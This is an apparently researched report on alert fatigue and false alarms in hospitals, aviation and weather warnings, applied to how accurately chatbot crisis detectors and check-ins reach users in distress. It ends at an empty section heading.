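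Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a rough substitute for false alarms because they couldn't check a million alerts by hand. They counted the effect of repeats as overload, but learned distrust explains it at least as well. A clinician who has twice found that a reminder doesn't apply to a patient has good reason to dismiss it the third time, even with no other alerts on the screen.

To test for desensitization, the researchers followed six new reminders for at least six months each. Only one showed the early peak and later decline that desensitization would produce. It recommended flu vaccination for patients over 65, and the decline was probably seasonal, since more patients would have been vaccinated elsewhere by the end of winter. Two others rose slowly and then declined slowly, and the remaining three showed no clear trend.

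The comparison was between clinicians, so those who got more reminders per visit may have differed in other ways, such as having sicker patients. Clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, the opposite of what overload would cause. Ancker and colleagues suspected that some unmeasured feature of the patients explained this. Desensitization would also have been hard to detect, because these clinicians had already seen thousands of reminders in the same format. A new message in that format may not have seemed new to them, and any early enthusiasm could have worn off years before.

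### An alert that did wear off

*Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) did find a decline. The 178 physicians in the study received alerts about patients who might be suitable for a clinical trial. Over 36 weeks, their response rate fell from about 50% to about 35%.

This decline was about 2.7% every two weeks, not every week as Ancker and colleagues describe it. Embi and Leonard's abstract gives the decline as 2.7% "for each advancing time period", and Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations* reports that each period lasted two weeks. Over 36 weeks, that rate would bring 50% down to about 31%, slightly below the actual figure because the decline levelled off. A weekly fall of 2.7% would bring it down to about 19%. The correction halves the apparent speed of fatigue, which matters to anyone using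 this study to predict how long people would keep responding to a chatbot's check-ins.

The physicians' referrals declined more than their clicks. According to Health Data Management, the share of alerts that led to a referral fell from about 33% to 9%. The researchers thought the alerts might eventually not be worth the small disruption they caused. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because physicians who have already referred their most suitable patients have fewer left to refer. But a company that counted only clicks on a check-in could miss most of a similar decline in what users do afterward.

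Several explanations could reconcile the two studies. Embi and Leonard's physicians repeatedly saw the same request for a research project, while Ancker's clinicians got varied reminders about the care of the patient in front of them. A vaccination reminder stays useful for each new patient, however often the clinician has seen it. The decline in responses in Embi and Leonard's study could also reflect learned distrust, if many of the suggested patients turned out to be unsuitable. We can't tell from response rates alone whether physicians have stopped noticing an alert or have learned that it is usually wrong.

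In *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020) found another delayed decline in how often doctors heeded alerts, at a hospital in Seoul. The hospital's new system showed drug alerts as text beneath the prescription, without interrupting the doctor. Over 18 months, 993 doctors overrode 61.9% of 2.7 million alerts, which is towards the low end of the usual range. But even though the alerts didn't interrupt them, doctors began to override a larger share after about a year, and the rate averaged 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The number of alerts rose at around the same time, and doctors who received more alerts had larger increases in their override rates, so overload may explain this decline better than familiarity does.

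### Which cause has the most support?

Overload is the explanation with the most direct support in hospitals, at least for on-screen alerts. Besides their own results, Ancker and colleagues cite a study by Miller and colleagues of alerts about the blood thinner warfarin. In that study, only the number of non-critical alerts arriving at the same time predicted inappropriate overrides. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary override rate because inappropriate overrides are mistakes. They also cite a trial by Baseman and colleagues of public health messages sent by email, fax or text. The odds that recipients remembered the content fell by 41% for each additional message per week.

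Learned distrust probably matters just as much, although hospital researchers have seldom measured it separately. Staff have good reason to distrust alarms that are wrong nine times out of ten, and the filmed nurses did respond more slowly to patients whose monitors had produced many useless alarms. Laboratory experiments test this better because they can vary the false alarm rate while holding other things constant. One clinician interviewed at a Boston hospital for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* often disagreed with the alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and couldn't remember ever catching a new case because of it. But another found false positives tolerable "for things that are more serious", so chatbot users may tolerate more errors in crisis messages than in suggestions to take a break.

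Desensitization has the weakest support. The patient's death in 2010 looks like an example, since staff didn't recall hearing the alarms. The decline in responses that Embi and Leonard found may be another, but staff were still responding to about a third of the alerts after 36 weeks. Familiarity alone doesn't seem to make staff quickly start ignoring a useful alert, but this has hardly been tested because few hospital alerts are both useful and frequent.

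### Does cutting alerts bring the response back?

If overload and distrust are the main causes, removing useless alerts should help with both. Hospitals have shown they can cut the number of alerts, but it is much less clear that staff then respond better to those that remain.

After one children's hospital retired irrelevant drug interaction alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%, according to Ancker and colleagues. The share of alerts that pharmacists accepted therefore doubled, from 7% to 14%, but this could happen without pharmacists becoming any more attentive. Suppose that they get 1,000 alerts and accept 70. If the hospital deletes 500 alerts that they always overrode, they will accept 70 out of 500, which is 14%. Deleting useless alerts still saves time.

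A drop in clicks per alert can look like fatigue even when clinicians use the alert just as often for each patient. In *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support*, a redesign raised the number of times an alert appeared from 1.12 to 4.92 per patient, but clinicians clicked its link 0.67 times per patient both before and after. Clicks per alert therefore fell from about 60% to 14%.

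In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (2018), Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues tested the effect of reducing the number of alarms in a simulated hospital unit. Thirty nurses and nursing assistants looked after three mannequins while making calls and entering test results. Half faced 18 alarms, and the other half faced 11 because the researchers had removed seven that needed no action. The group with 18 alarms dealt with 68.9% of them, while the group with 11 dealt with 86.7%.

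This result is also weaker than it sounds. The percentages come to about 12 alarms in the first group and between 9 and 10 in the second, and both groups had the same eight alarms that needed action. The published rates don't show whether the second group caught more of those eight. The drop in the share of alarms handled incorrectly, from 9.5% to 2.6%, is more convincing. Participants also reported a lower workload. The sessions were too short to show whether people who have distrusted alarms for years would start to trust them again.

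Results from working hospitals are modest. A transplant and cardiac intensive care unit switched off several kinds of heart-rhythm alarm, delayed others, turned down the volume and gave nurses standard training. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service* found that these changes were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue. The study measured nurses' attitudes, which may recover more slowly than their behaviour or may reflect the many alarms that remained.

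Training seems to help when it changes how staff deal with each alarm. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9% after nurses received a manual. An effective response meant checking the alarm and then dealing with its cause or telling a doctor, so this measures behaviour more directly than an override rate does. But nurses still silenced, delayed or ignored more than half of the alarms. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) cites a study by Bi and colleagues in which training that included setting alarms for individual patients reduced both false alarms and alarm fatigue. Because false alarms also fell, it's hard to tell how much of the drop in fatigue came from the training itself.

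Recent reviews haven't settled the question. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) found only nine eligible studies from 2021 to 2025, ranging from quality improvement projects to interviews. New devices are also adding alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. In some cases, staff switched the alarms off because earlier experience had been so exhausting.

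Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences. A hospital could use the same measure to test for recovery. It would record how often staff respond correctly to an important alert, remove the useless alerts around it while leaving that one unchanged, and see whether correct responses increase. Chatbot companies could run a similar test by halving the number of break suggestions for a random group of users and seeing whether that group responds appropriately to a crisis message more often.

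## How do false alarms affect trust in later warnings?

In laboratory experiments, false alarms mostly make people slower to respond to the next alarm, or less likely to respond at all. Outside the laboratory the effect is much less consistent, and some people keep responding to warnings that are often wrong.

### Why detectors raise false alarms

A detector typically gives each situation a score and sounds an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The scores of safe and dangerous situations overlap. For example, burnt toast can produce more smoke than a small fire. A lower threshold therefore catches more fires but also causes more false alarms.

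The table shows this for a hypothetical detector that scores 1,000 situations, 100 of them dangerous. The scores in each group follow a bell curve, and the average for the dangerous group is two standard deviations higher. Only the threshold differs between the rows.

| Threshold | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | Share of all situations judged correctly |
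|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 2 | 450 | 18% | 55% |
| Middle | 84 | 16 | 143 | 37% | 84% |
| High | 50 | 50 | 20 | 71% | 93% |

As the threshold drops, each extra danger caught brings more false alarms. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches 34 more dangers and adds 123 false alarms, or about four for each extra danger. Moving from the middle to the low threshold catches only 14 more and adds 307 false alarms, or about 22 for each. Reducing both missed dangers and false alarms would require a better detector.

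In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe tested student pilots with an alert for conflicts, defined as aircraft that would pass within three miles. Lowering the alert's threshold increased the number of conflicts it caught from 36 to 42 out of 46, and the number of false alarms from 10 to 16.

That trade looks good because more than half of the aircraft in the experiment were on a conflicting course. If only one in a hundred had been, about 97% of the alerts would have been false at the higher threshold and 98% at the lower one. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) points out that when the danger is rare, even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often give mostly false alarms.

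Designers usually set the alarm threshold low because they assume that missing a danger does more harm than a false alarm. This is often true of a single alarm, but it leaves out how a false alarm affects people's response to the next one.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, credits the name "cry wolf effect" to Shlomo Breznitz, who studied how people react to a threat after an earlier one did not occur. A false alarm could make people less afraid of the next threat without changing how they respond to it, so later researchers recorded how often and how fast people responded to alarms.

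Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students showed probability matching, meaning they responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If a quarter were true, they answered roughly a quarter. The rest of the students answered all of the alarms or none.

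Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones and minds missing a true alarm as much as answering a false one. If 75% of alarms are true, answering every one is right 75% of the time, while answering a random three-quarters of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Matching is more worrying when few alarms are true. If only a quarter are, someone who answers a random quarter of them will miss three-quarters of the real emergencies. The students may not have chosen at random, though, since the alarms also varied in urgency.

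Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues in which people ran a simulated chemical plant where between 10% and 90% of the alarms were correct. When participants couldn't check an alarm, most answered nearly all the alarms or ignored nearly all of them, rather than matching their response rate to the share of correct alarms. They ignored nearly all only when half or fewer were correct.

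Manzey and colleagues then let participants check whether each alarm was true. Participants ignored far fewer alarms, even when checking took more effort. But they went back to ignoring alarms when the researchers made the other task harder. It may therefore be hard to tell whether people ignore alarms because of distrust or overload, since a busy person has less time to find out whether a doubtful alarm is real.

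Schuler also pooled 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once with help from an imperfect automated aid. For every ten-percentage-point rise in the share of correct alarms, the share that people followed without checking rose by about seven points. The share they checked fell by about five points, although only three papers reported this. Compliance seems to rise steadily with accuracy instead of collapsing below some critical level.

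### Do false alarms do more damage than misses?

Joachim Meyer introduced the distinction between compliance and reliance. He argued that false alarms should reduce compliance because they make an alarm less informative, while misses should reduce reliance because they make silence less informative. Someone whose smoke alarm goes off whenever they make toast still has no reason to worry when it is quiet.

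*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge for failures. Each student completed 80 trials, half of which contained a failure. One group had no alarm, another had a perfect one, and the other two had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. One of those two alarms caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, while the other raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures.

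| Alarm | Average time to report any failure | Average time to report a failure after a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 seconds | Not applicable |
| Perfect | 0.42 seconds | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 0.88 seconds | 0.37 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 1.91 seconds | 1.69 seconds |

Students whose alarm tended to go off falsely took more than twice as long to report a failure as students with no alarm. They still responded to it, agreeing with 93% of the correct alarms and rejecting about two-thirds of the false ones. They seem to have checked the gauge every time.

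Misses had the effect Meyer predicted. Students with the miss-prone alarm watched the gauge more, but when the alarm sounded they responded as quickly as students with the perfect one. Contrary to the prediction, false alarms damaged reliance as well as compliance. Even when no alarm sounded, students whose alarm was prone to false alarms tracked the target worse than those with the perfect alarm, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and may come to distrust the whole system.

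However, overload rather than distrust could explain part of the difference, because the false-alarm group heard 72 alarms and the miss group heard eight. The groups were also small, with about eight students each, and a student who overlooked a failure lost at most part of a bonus.

Other experiments had mixed results. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler retested whether compliance and reliance are independent, and Schuler lists the result among those in which false alarms affected both. But when Wickens and Colcombe lowered the threshold of their aircraft alert, the student pilots complied less, yet judged conflicts more accurately and did better at their main task, which was similar to flying. In that experiment, 28% of the alerts were false, compared with 44% for the students watching the gauge.

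People can also be more sensitive to misses than to false alarms. Schuler describes an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which people followed about 25% fewer alarms without checking when the share of correct alarms fell from 90% to 70%. For silence, a fall from 98% to 93% correct had the same effect. So false alarms are not always worse than misses, but they can spread distrust further. A parent who has had several false alerts from a chatbot might also take less comfort from its silence.

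### What the 70% figure measures

People who design alarms often quote a rule that an automated aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than none. The rule comes from a 2007 analysis in which Wickens and Dixon compared how well people did a task with and without an imperfect aid. They scored 35 comparisons by whether the aid made performance significantly better or worse, then fitted a line through the scores, which crossed from harm to benefit at 70% (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, *Separation Management*, 2012).

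Reliability here means the share of all situations that the aid judged correctly, including those in which it rightly stayed silent. It is easy to confuse with sensitivity, the share of dangers that the aid detects. *On the alert*, a workshop report on prescribing alerts (Coleman, van der Sijs and colleagues, 2013), describes the 70% as a minimum sensitivity. The two measures rank the three thresholds in the table in opposite orders. The low threshold has a sensitivity of 98% but a reliability of 55%, whereas the high threshold misses half of the dangers and has a reliability of 93%. An alarm that never sounded would be 90% reliable, because 90% of the situations involve no danger.

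The rule also makes the figure seem more certain than it is. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, and measured the size of each effect instead of only whether it was significant. They estimated the crossover at 65%, with a margin of error from 39% to 72%. Many participants were students, and the tasks included simulated flying, baggage screening and searching for targets on a screen.

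Only two of the 12 studies, both from the same research group, found that an aid made performance worse. One was the experiment with the joystick and the gauge. Without those two, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossover.

They also found no reliable link between the share of alarms that were correct and how much the aid helped. In one of the studies, by St. John and Manes, only 23% of an aid's alerts were correct, yet students searched much better with it than without it.

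Schuler found a different threshold, also near 70%. When about 70% of alarms were correct, people were as likely to follow an alarm without checking it as they were to check it. This threshold describes when people start double-checking, not when an alarm becomes useless. A chatbot company can't use either figure to determine how accurate its check-ins need to be.

### Air traffic controllers who kept responding

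In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records around 497 alerts at five US facilities. The alerts warned air traffic controllers that two aircraft were about to come too close, and 47% of them were false. Controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts did not miss more true ones or respond more slowly, and their aircraft did not come too close more often. This suggests that the false alarms had not made controllers distrust the alerts.

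The study compared only five facilities. Controllers also often acted before the alert sounded, which suggests that they were watching the aircraft themselves and didn't depend on the alert. This makes the study a weak test of whether people keep trusting an alarm they need, and a chatbot user in a crisis may need one because nobody else is watching.

False alerts can be much more common than this. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at US en route centres were nuisances. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* examined 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in West Africa and found that all but two were false, partly because the system had misaligned data on the aircraft's positions. Controllers who kept responding when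 about half the alerts were false might not respond when nearly all are.

### Tornado and frost warnings

Members of the public usually have less training and less independent information than controllers. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States with different false alarm rates for tornado warnings. It found strong statistical evidence that tornadoes killed and injured more people where recent local warnings had more often been false. This is the most serious evidence for a cry wolf effect because it concerns deaths and injuries rather than laboratory responses.

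*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that neither the number of tornado warnings in a county nor the share that were false predicted whether people in the southeastern United States took protective action. People thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate. Those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

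It's hard to see how false alarms could make people distrust warnings if they don't know how often the warnings are false. Areas with many false alarms may have more casualties for another reason, such as storms that are harder to forecast. Or people may misreport their own behaviour, in which case casualty records would be the better guide.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, avoided both problems by running an experiment. Participants used a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. The researchers varied how many false alarms participants experienced. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the 354 participants showed a significant but moderate cry wolf effect. The town was imaginary,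 however, and people may be more cautious when their own lives are at risk.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that US forecasters raised their threshold for issuing a tornado warning. They now issue fewer false alarms, but they miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Simmons told the Monitor that reducing false alarms still had merit.

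### Why some people keep responding

The harm from ignoring a real danger probably explains much of the difference. Suppose a share *p* of warnings are correct, responding to a false alarm does harm *C*, and ignoring a real danger does harm *L*. Responding is worthwhile if *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *L*). If ignoring a real tornado is 99 times as bad as sheltering for nothing, people should shelter even if only slightly more than one warning in 100 is correct. If the two errors are equally bad, responding is worthwhile only if more than half of the warnings are correct. By the same reasoning, a chatbot user could sensibly ignore break suggestions that are right 40% of the time and still read crisis messages that are right 10% of the time.

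People who can easily check an alarm also have less reason to ignore it, as the chemical plant experiments found. Users can check a question about their mood almost instantly by considering how they feel, which should make such questions easier to tolerate. However, someone in distress may not recognise it or may not want to.

Trust may also depend on whether a false alarm looked reasonable. Rein and colleagues point out that two aircraft just over five miles apart at the same height do not count as a conflict, but many controllers would watch them anyway. An alert about that pair is technically false but gives the controller little reason to distrust the system. Similarly, a user who has just described a funeral can see why a chatbot asked how they were coping, even if they are fine. They would have more reason to lose trust if it asked after a joke about dying of embarrassment. These studies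 did not vary how reasonable the false alarms looked, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

Stating uncertainty can also reduce the damage. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, which tested forecasts in a decision game, found that giving people the probability of a danger persuaded them to act more often than a flat recommendation did. The flat recommendation was more vulnerable to the cry wolf effect because it implied a false certainty. Giving people both kept most of the benefits of each. But Wickens and Colcombe's student pilots did no better with an alert that had an intermediate "maybe" level, so expressing doubt may help less when people are busy with another task.

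Telling people that a system is reliable may not help. Schuler describes a study by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which participants received true or false statements about the reliability of an aid that was right 75% of the time. Over two or four days, the statements made no difference to how much participants complied with the aid or relied on it.

Trust also seems easier to lose than to regain. In experiments that Schuler describes, Hutchinson and colleagues had people identify vessels with help from an aid whose reliability changed between 55% and 95%. People sharply reduced their use of the aid when it got worse, but increased it only slowly when it got better. The aid identified ships and did not sound alarms, so the result may not apply exactly to check-ins. If it does, a company that launches an inaccurate check-in and fixes it a month later could wait much longer than a month for users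 to take it seriously again.

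## How many check-ins would reach someone in distress?

Very few people write to a chatbot about suicide in any given week, so even an accurate detector would send most of its crisis messages to people who are not in crisis. A much larger share of check-ins aimed at ordinary low mood would reach someone who feels low, but users would get far more of them.

### How common is distress among users?

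*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society put the numbers at 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania.

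The shares of messages are smaller, with about 0.05%, or one in 2,000, containing signs of suicidal thinking or intent and 0.01% containing signs of psychosis or mania. The suicide figures for messages and users aren't directly comparable, because only the message figure includes implicit signs.

OpenAI made these estimates by writing detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like and using them to analyse real traffic. It said the analysis was initial and the results could change materially. It doesn't appear to have published newer estimates, and OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says only that such cases are uncommon.

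The 0.15% figure could be much too high or much too low, because OpenAI hasn't published the error rates of the system that produced it. Suppose the figure is simply the share of users the system flagged, with no correction for errors. If the system missed half of the real cases and never flagged anyone wrongly, the true share would be 0.3%. If it caught 90% of real cases but wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, the true share would be about 0.06%. Neither estimate would include people who are suicidal but never mention it to ChatGPT.

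Base rates also differ between products. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied Ash, Slingshot AI's chatbot for mental health support. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, or 1%. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.2%. The rate is higher than ChatGPT's, as you'd expect for a mental health service, but it is a share of conversations instead of weekly users and includes self-harm without suicidal intent.

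### How many flags would be right?

The positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, follows from the base rate and the detector's accuracy:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator of the fraction is the share of all users the detector flags correctly, and the denominator is that share plus the share it flags wrongly.

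At OpenAI's figure of 0.15%, 150 of every 100,000 weekly users are in crisis. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 135 of them. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of the other 99,850 users, or about 999. Only 135 of the 1,134 people flagged, or 12%, are in crisis. The table compares this with other ways of choosing who gets a check-in, including some aimed at low mood, which is assumed to affect one user in ten.

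| Target | Who gets a check-in | Correct check-ins | Unnecessary check-ins | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis (150 people) | Users flagged at 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 135 | 999 | 12% |
| Crisis (150 people) | Users flagged at 90% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 135 | 100 | 57% |
| Crisis (150 people) | Everyone | 150 | 99,850 | 0.15% |
| Low mood (10,000 people) | Users flagged at 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
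| Low mood (10,000 people) | Users flagged at 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 9,000 | 9,000 | 50% |
| Low mood (10,000 people) | Everyone | 10,000 | 90,000 | 10% |

When few people are in crisis, the share of flags that are correct depends much more on specificity than on sensitivity. Catching all 150 people in crisis instead of 135 would raise that share only from 12% to 13%, while cutting false flags by 90% would raise it to 57%. For nine in ten flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only 15 of the 99,850 people who are not in crisis, a specificity of 99.985%.

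A detector can be useful even if only 12% of the people it flags are in crisis. Those people are still about 80 times as likely to be in crisis as the average user, and a crisis message takes little effort to read. But the 12% depends on the base rate estimate. If the true base rate were 0.06%, the figure would be about 5%, and if it were 0.3%, about 21%.

If a timed check-in were meant to reach people in crisis and went to everyone, it would be relevant to one person in 667. But many timed check-ins appear only after hours of use, so they don't go to everyone. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news story based on a Reuters report, gives OpenAI's figure that fewer than 2% of teenage users chat for more than three hours at a stretch. If 150 of 100,000 teenagers were in crisis, and they were no more likely than the rest to chat for that long, a reminder every three hours would reach at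 most three of the 150.

Teenagers in crisis may well be more likely to have long sessions, since the study by OpenAI and MIT found the worst outcomes among the heaviest users. If they were ten times as likely, the reminder would reach up to 30 of the 150 in crisis and miss at least 120. About one recipient in 67 would be in crisis. Break suggestions have other purposes, but they are a poor way to find people in crisis.

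### How false flags add up over a year

At 99% weekly specificity, a user who is never in distress has a 1% chance of a false flag each week. If the errors are independent, the chance of avoiding one for all 52 weeks is 0.99^52, or about 59%, so about 41% of these users would get at least one false flag in a year. At 99.9% specificity, about 5% would.

The errors probably aren't independent, because people tend to write about the same things from week to week. Anthropic says the classifier behind Claude's crisis banner flags fictional scenarios about suicide or self-harm as well as possible suicidal thoughts. A crime novelist might see the banner often, while someone who only asks about spreadsheets never sees it. In the extreme case, the detector would wrongly flag the same 1% of users every week. Far fewer people would get a false flag, but each of them would get 52 a year and have good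 reason to stop reading the banner. Some of them may write about dark subjects because they are struggling, so they could be the people who most need to notice it later.

A detector that checks each message separately has many more chances to be wrong. If its specificity is 99% per message and its errors are independent, it would wrongly flag 18% of people who send 20 messages in a week at least once. A company that advertises 99% specificity should state whether it means per message, per conversation or per week.

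### What changes if the target is low mood?

The assumption that one user in ten feels low is only an illustration, and such figures are uncertain. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that between 2% and 24% of people use chatbots for companionship or emotional support, which is different from feeling low but no easier to measure.

If one in ten users has low mood, 91% of the same detector's flags would be correct, compared with 12% for crises. That is probably too optimistic, since low mood is harder to spot than an explicit statement about suicide. But even at 90% specificity, half of the check-ins would be correct, and if the chatbot asked every user, the question would be relevant to one in ten.

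At 90% specificity, a detector aimed at low mood would send 18,000 check-ins a week to the 100,000 users, compared with 1,134 in the crisis example. The average user would get more than nine a year, and people who are often low would get many more. Aiming at low mood should therefore reduce learned distrust but make overload more likely.

### How accurate are real detectors?

OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have published the sensitivity or specificity of the detectors behind their crisis features. OpenAI acknowledges that it must tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its latest Claude models responded appropriately to at least 98.6% of test requests involving clear risk. That figure measures Claude's replies, so it can't be used to estimate how often the crisis banner appears for people who aren't at risk.

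Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) published error rates for other detectors in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*. They tested a filter from Verily, the health technology company where most of them work, on 1,800 messages they had generated with language models. Half of the messages described a crisis such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or abuse. They also tested the filter on 794 messages from a dataset published by the chipmaker NVIDIA, and compared it with general-purpose safety filters from OpenAI and NVIDIA.

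The table also includes a detector from Stamatis and colleagues. The last column applies the formula to ChatGPT's base rate of 0.15%. This favors the filters that Nelson and colleagues tested, because it assumes they would be as accurate over a user's whole week as on one message.

| Detector | Tested on | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags correct at a 0.15% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
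| Verily filter | Simulated messages | 99.0% | 99.2% | 16% |
| Verily filter | NVIDIA dataset | 98.2% | 85.9% | 1% |
| OpenAI moderation model | Simulated messages | 41.9% | 99.9% | 39% |
| OpenAI moderation model | NVIDIA dataset | 88.2% | 89.9% | 1% |
| NVIDIA filter | Simulated messages | 75.9% | 75.6% | 0.5% |
| Slingshot AI's audit model | Real Ash conversations | 100% | 99.16% | 15% |

The Verily filter wrongly flagged about 18 times as large a share of harmless messages in the NVIDIA dataset as in the simulated one. The simulated harmless messages were about things like appointments and insurance bills, which are easy to tell from a crisis, while those in the NVIDIA dataset came from a set about mental health. Most messages to a general chatbot are probably more like the simulated ones, so the filter's specificity in practice could lie between the values for the two datasets.

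The OpenAI model had low sensitivity on the simulated messages partly because it doesn't cover all the kinds of crisis that Verily's filter does. It is also a general moderation tool, and ChatGPT may use something else to detect crises. Nelson and colleagues conclude that people should check flags from even the best detectors.

The Ash study is more informative because it used real conversations, although the users had all agreed to share their data and several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI. A language model read each conversation four times, and a conversation was flagged if at least three readings found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Measured against the judgments of clinicians who couldn't see its results, the model caught all six real cases and wrongly flagged five of the other 594 conversations, so 55% of its flags were right. At ChatGPT's base rate, the same accuracy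 would mean only 15% were right. With only six cases, the model's true sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

That model was for auditing. A separate live classifier decides when Ash users see a crisis banner, and it missed more cases. Among 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 real cases that the audit model had flagged and the classifier had missed. Both had flagged another 456 conversations. Even if all of those were real cases, the classifier caught only 85% of the real cases that the audit model flagged. The chatbot itself offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 cases that the classifier missed.

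False flags also gave the researchers' clinicians more conversations than they could keep up with. For September 2025, the researchers asked them to review every conversation that the classifier had missed and the audit model had flagged at least once in four readings. Of these 276 conversations, 45 (16%) were real cases. For December, the researchers required three flags out of four, which left 68 conversations to review, of which 35 (51%) were real cases. The stricter rule seems to have done little harm. Among the 318 September conversations with only one or two flags, the researchers found none in which someone at risk had gone without crisis resources.

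### Can people check the flags?

Human review can make flags much more accurate. Suppose reviewers approve 90% of the correct flags in the 12% example and reject 95% of the false ones. About 122 correct flags and 50 false ones would remain, so 71% would be correct. But the system would catch 81% of people in crisis instead of 90%.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes this arrangement for a feature that alerts someone the user has chosen. Automated systems flag a conversation, and a small team of trained people reviews it, usually aiming to finish within an hour. But across 800 million weekly users, the detector in the example would flag about nine million people a week, and spending one minute on each would take nearly 3,800 full-time reviewers. Trusted Contact needs far fewer because it covers only users who have named a contact. Even so, Pulitzer Center's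 *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

A company with few reviewers has a reason to set a strict threshold, which means missing more people. Recent tests of ChatGPT's alerts to parents suggest that misses are a serious problem. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alerts arrived. The wider test produced two alerts from 450 prompts (Tech Times UK, *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026).

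OpenAI disputes the findings. It told reporters that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early, according to 凤凰网. The testers replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. One alert could cover a whole conversation, so two alerts in 450 prompts doesn't mean a sensitivity of 0.4%. But the system missed some very explicit messages.

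A chatbot can notice distress and still send no message. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, a page from an app maker, cites a result in which a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner for only 4 of 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts. The same failure to act on detected distress could explain that result.

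### Why text is a weak guide to how someone is

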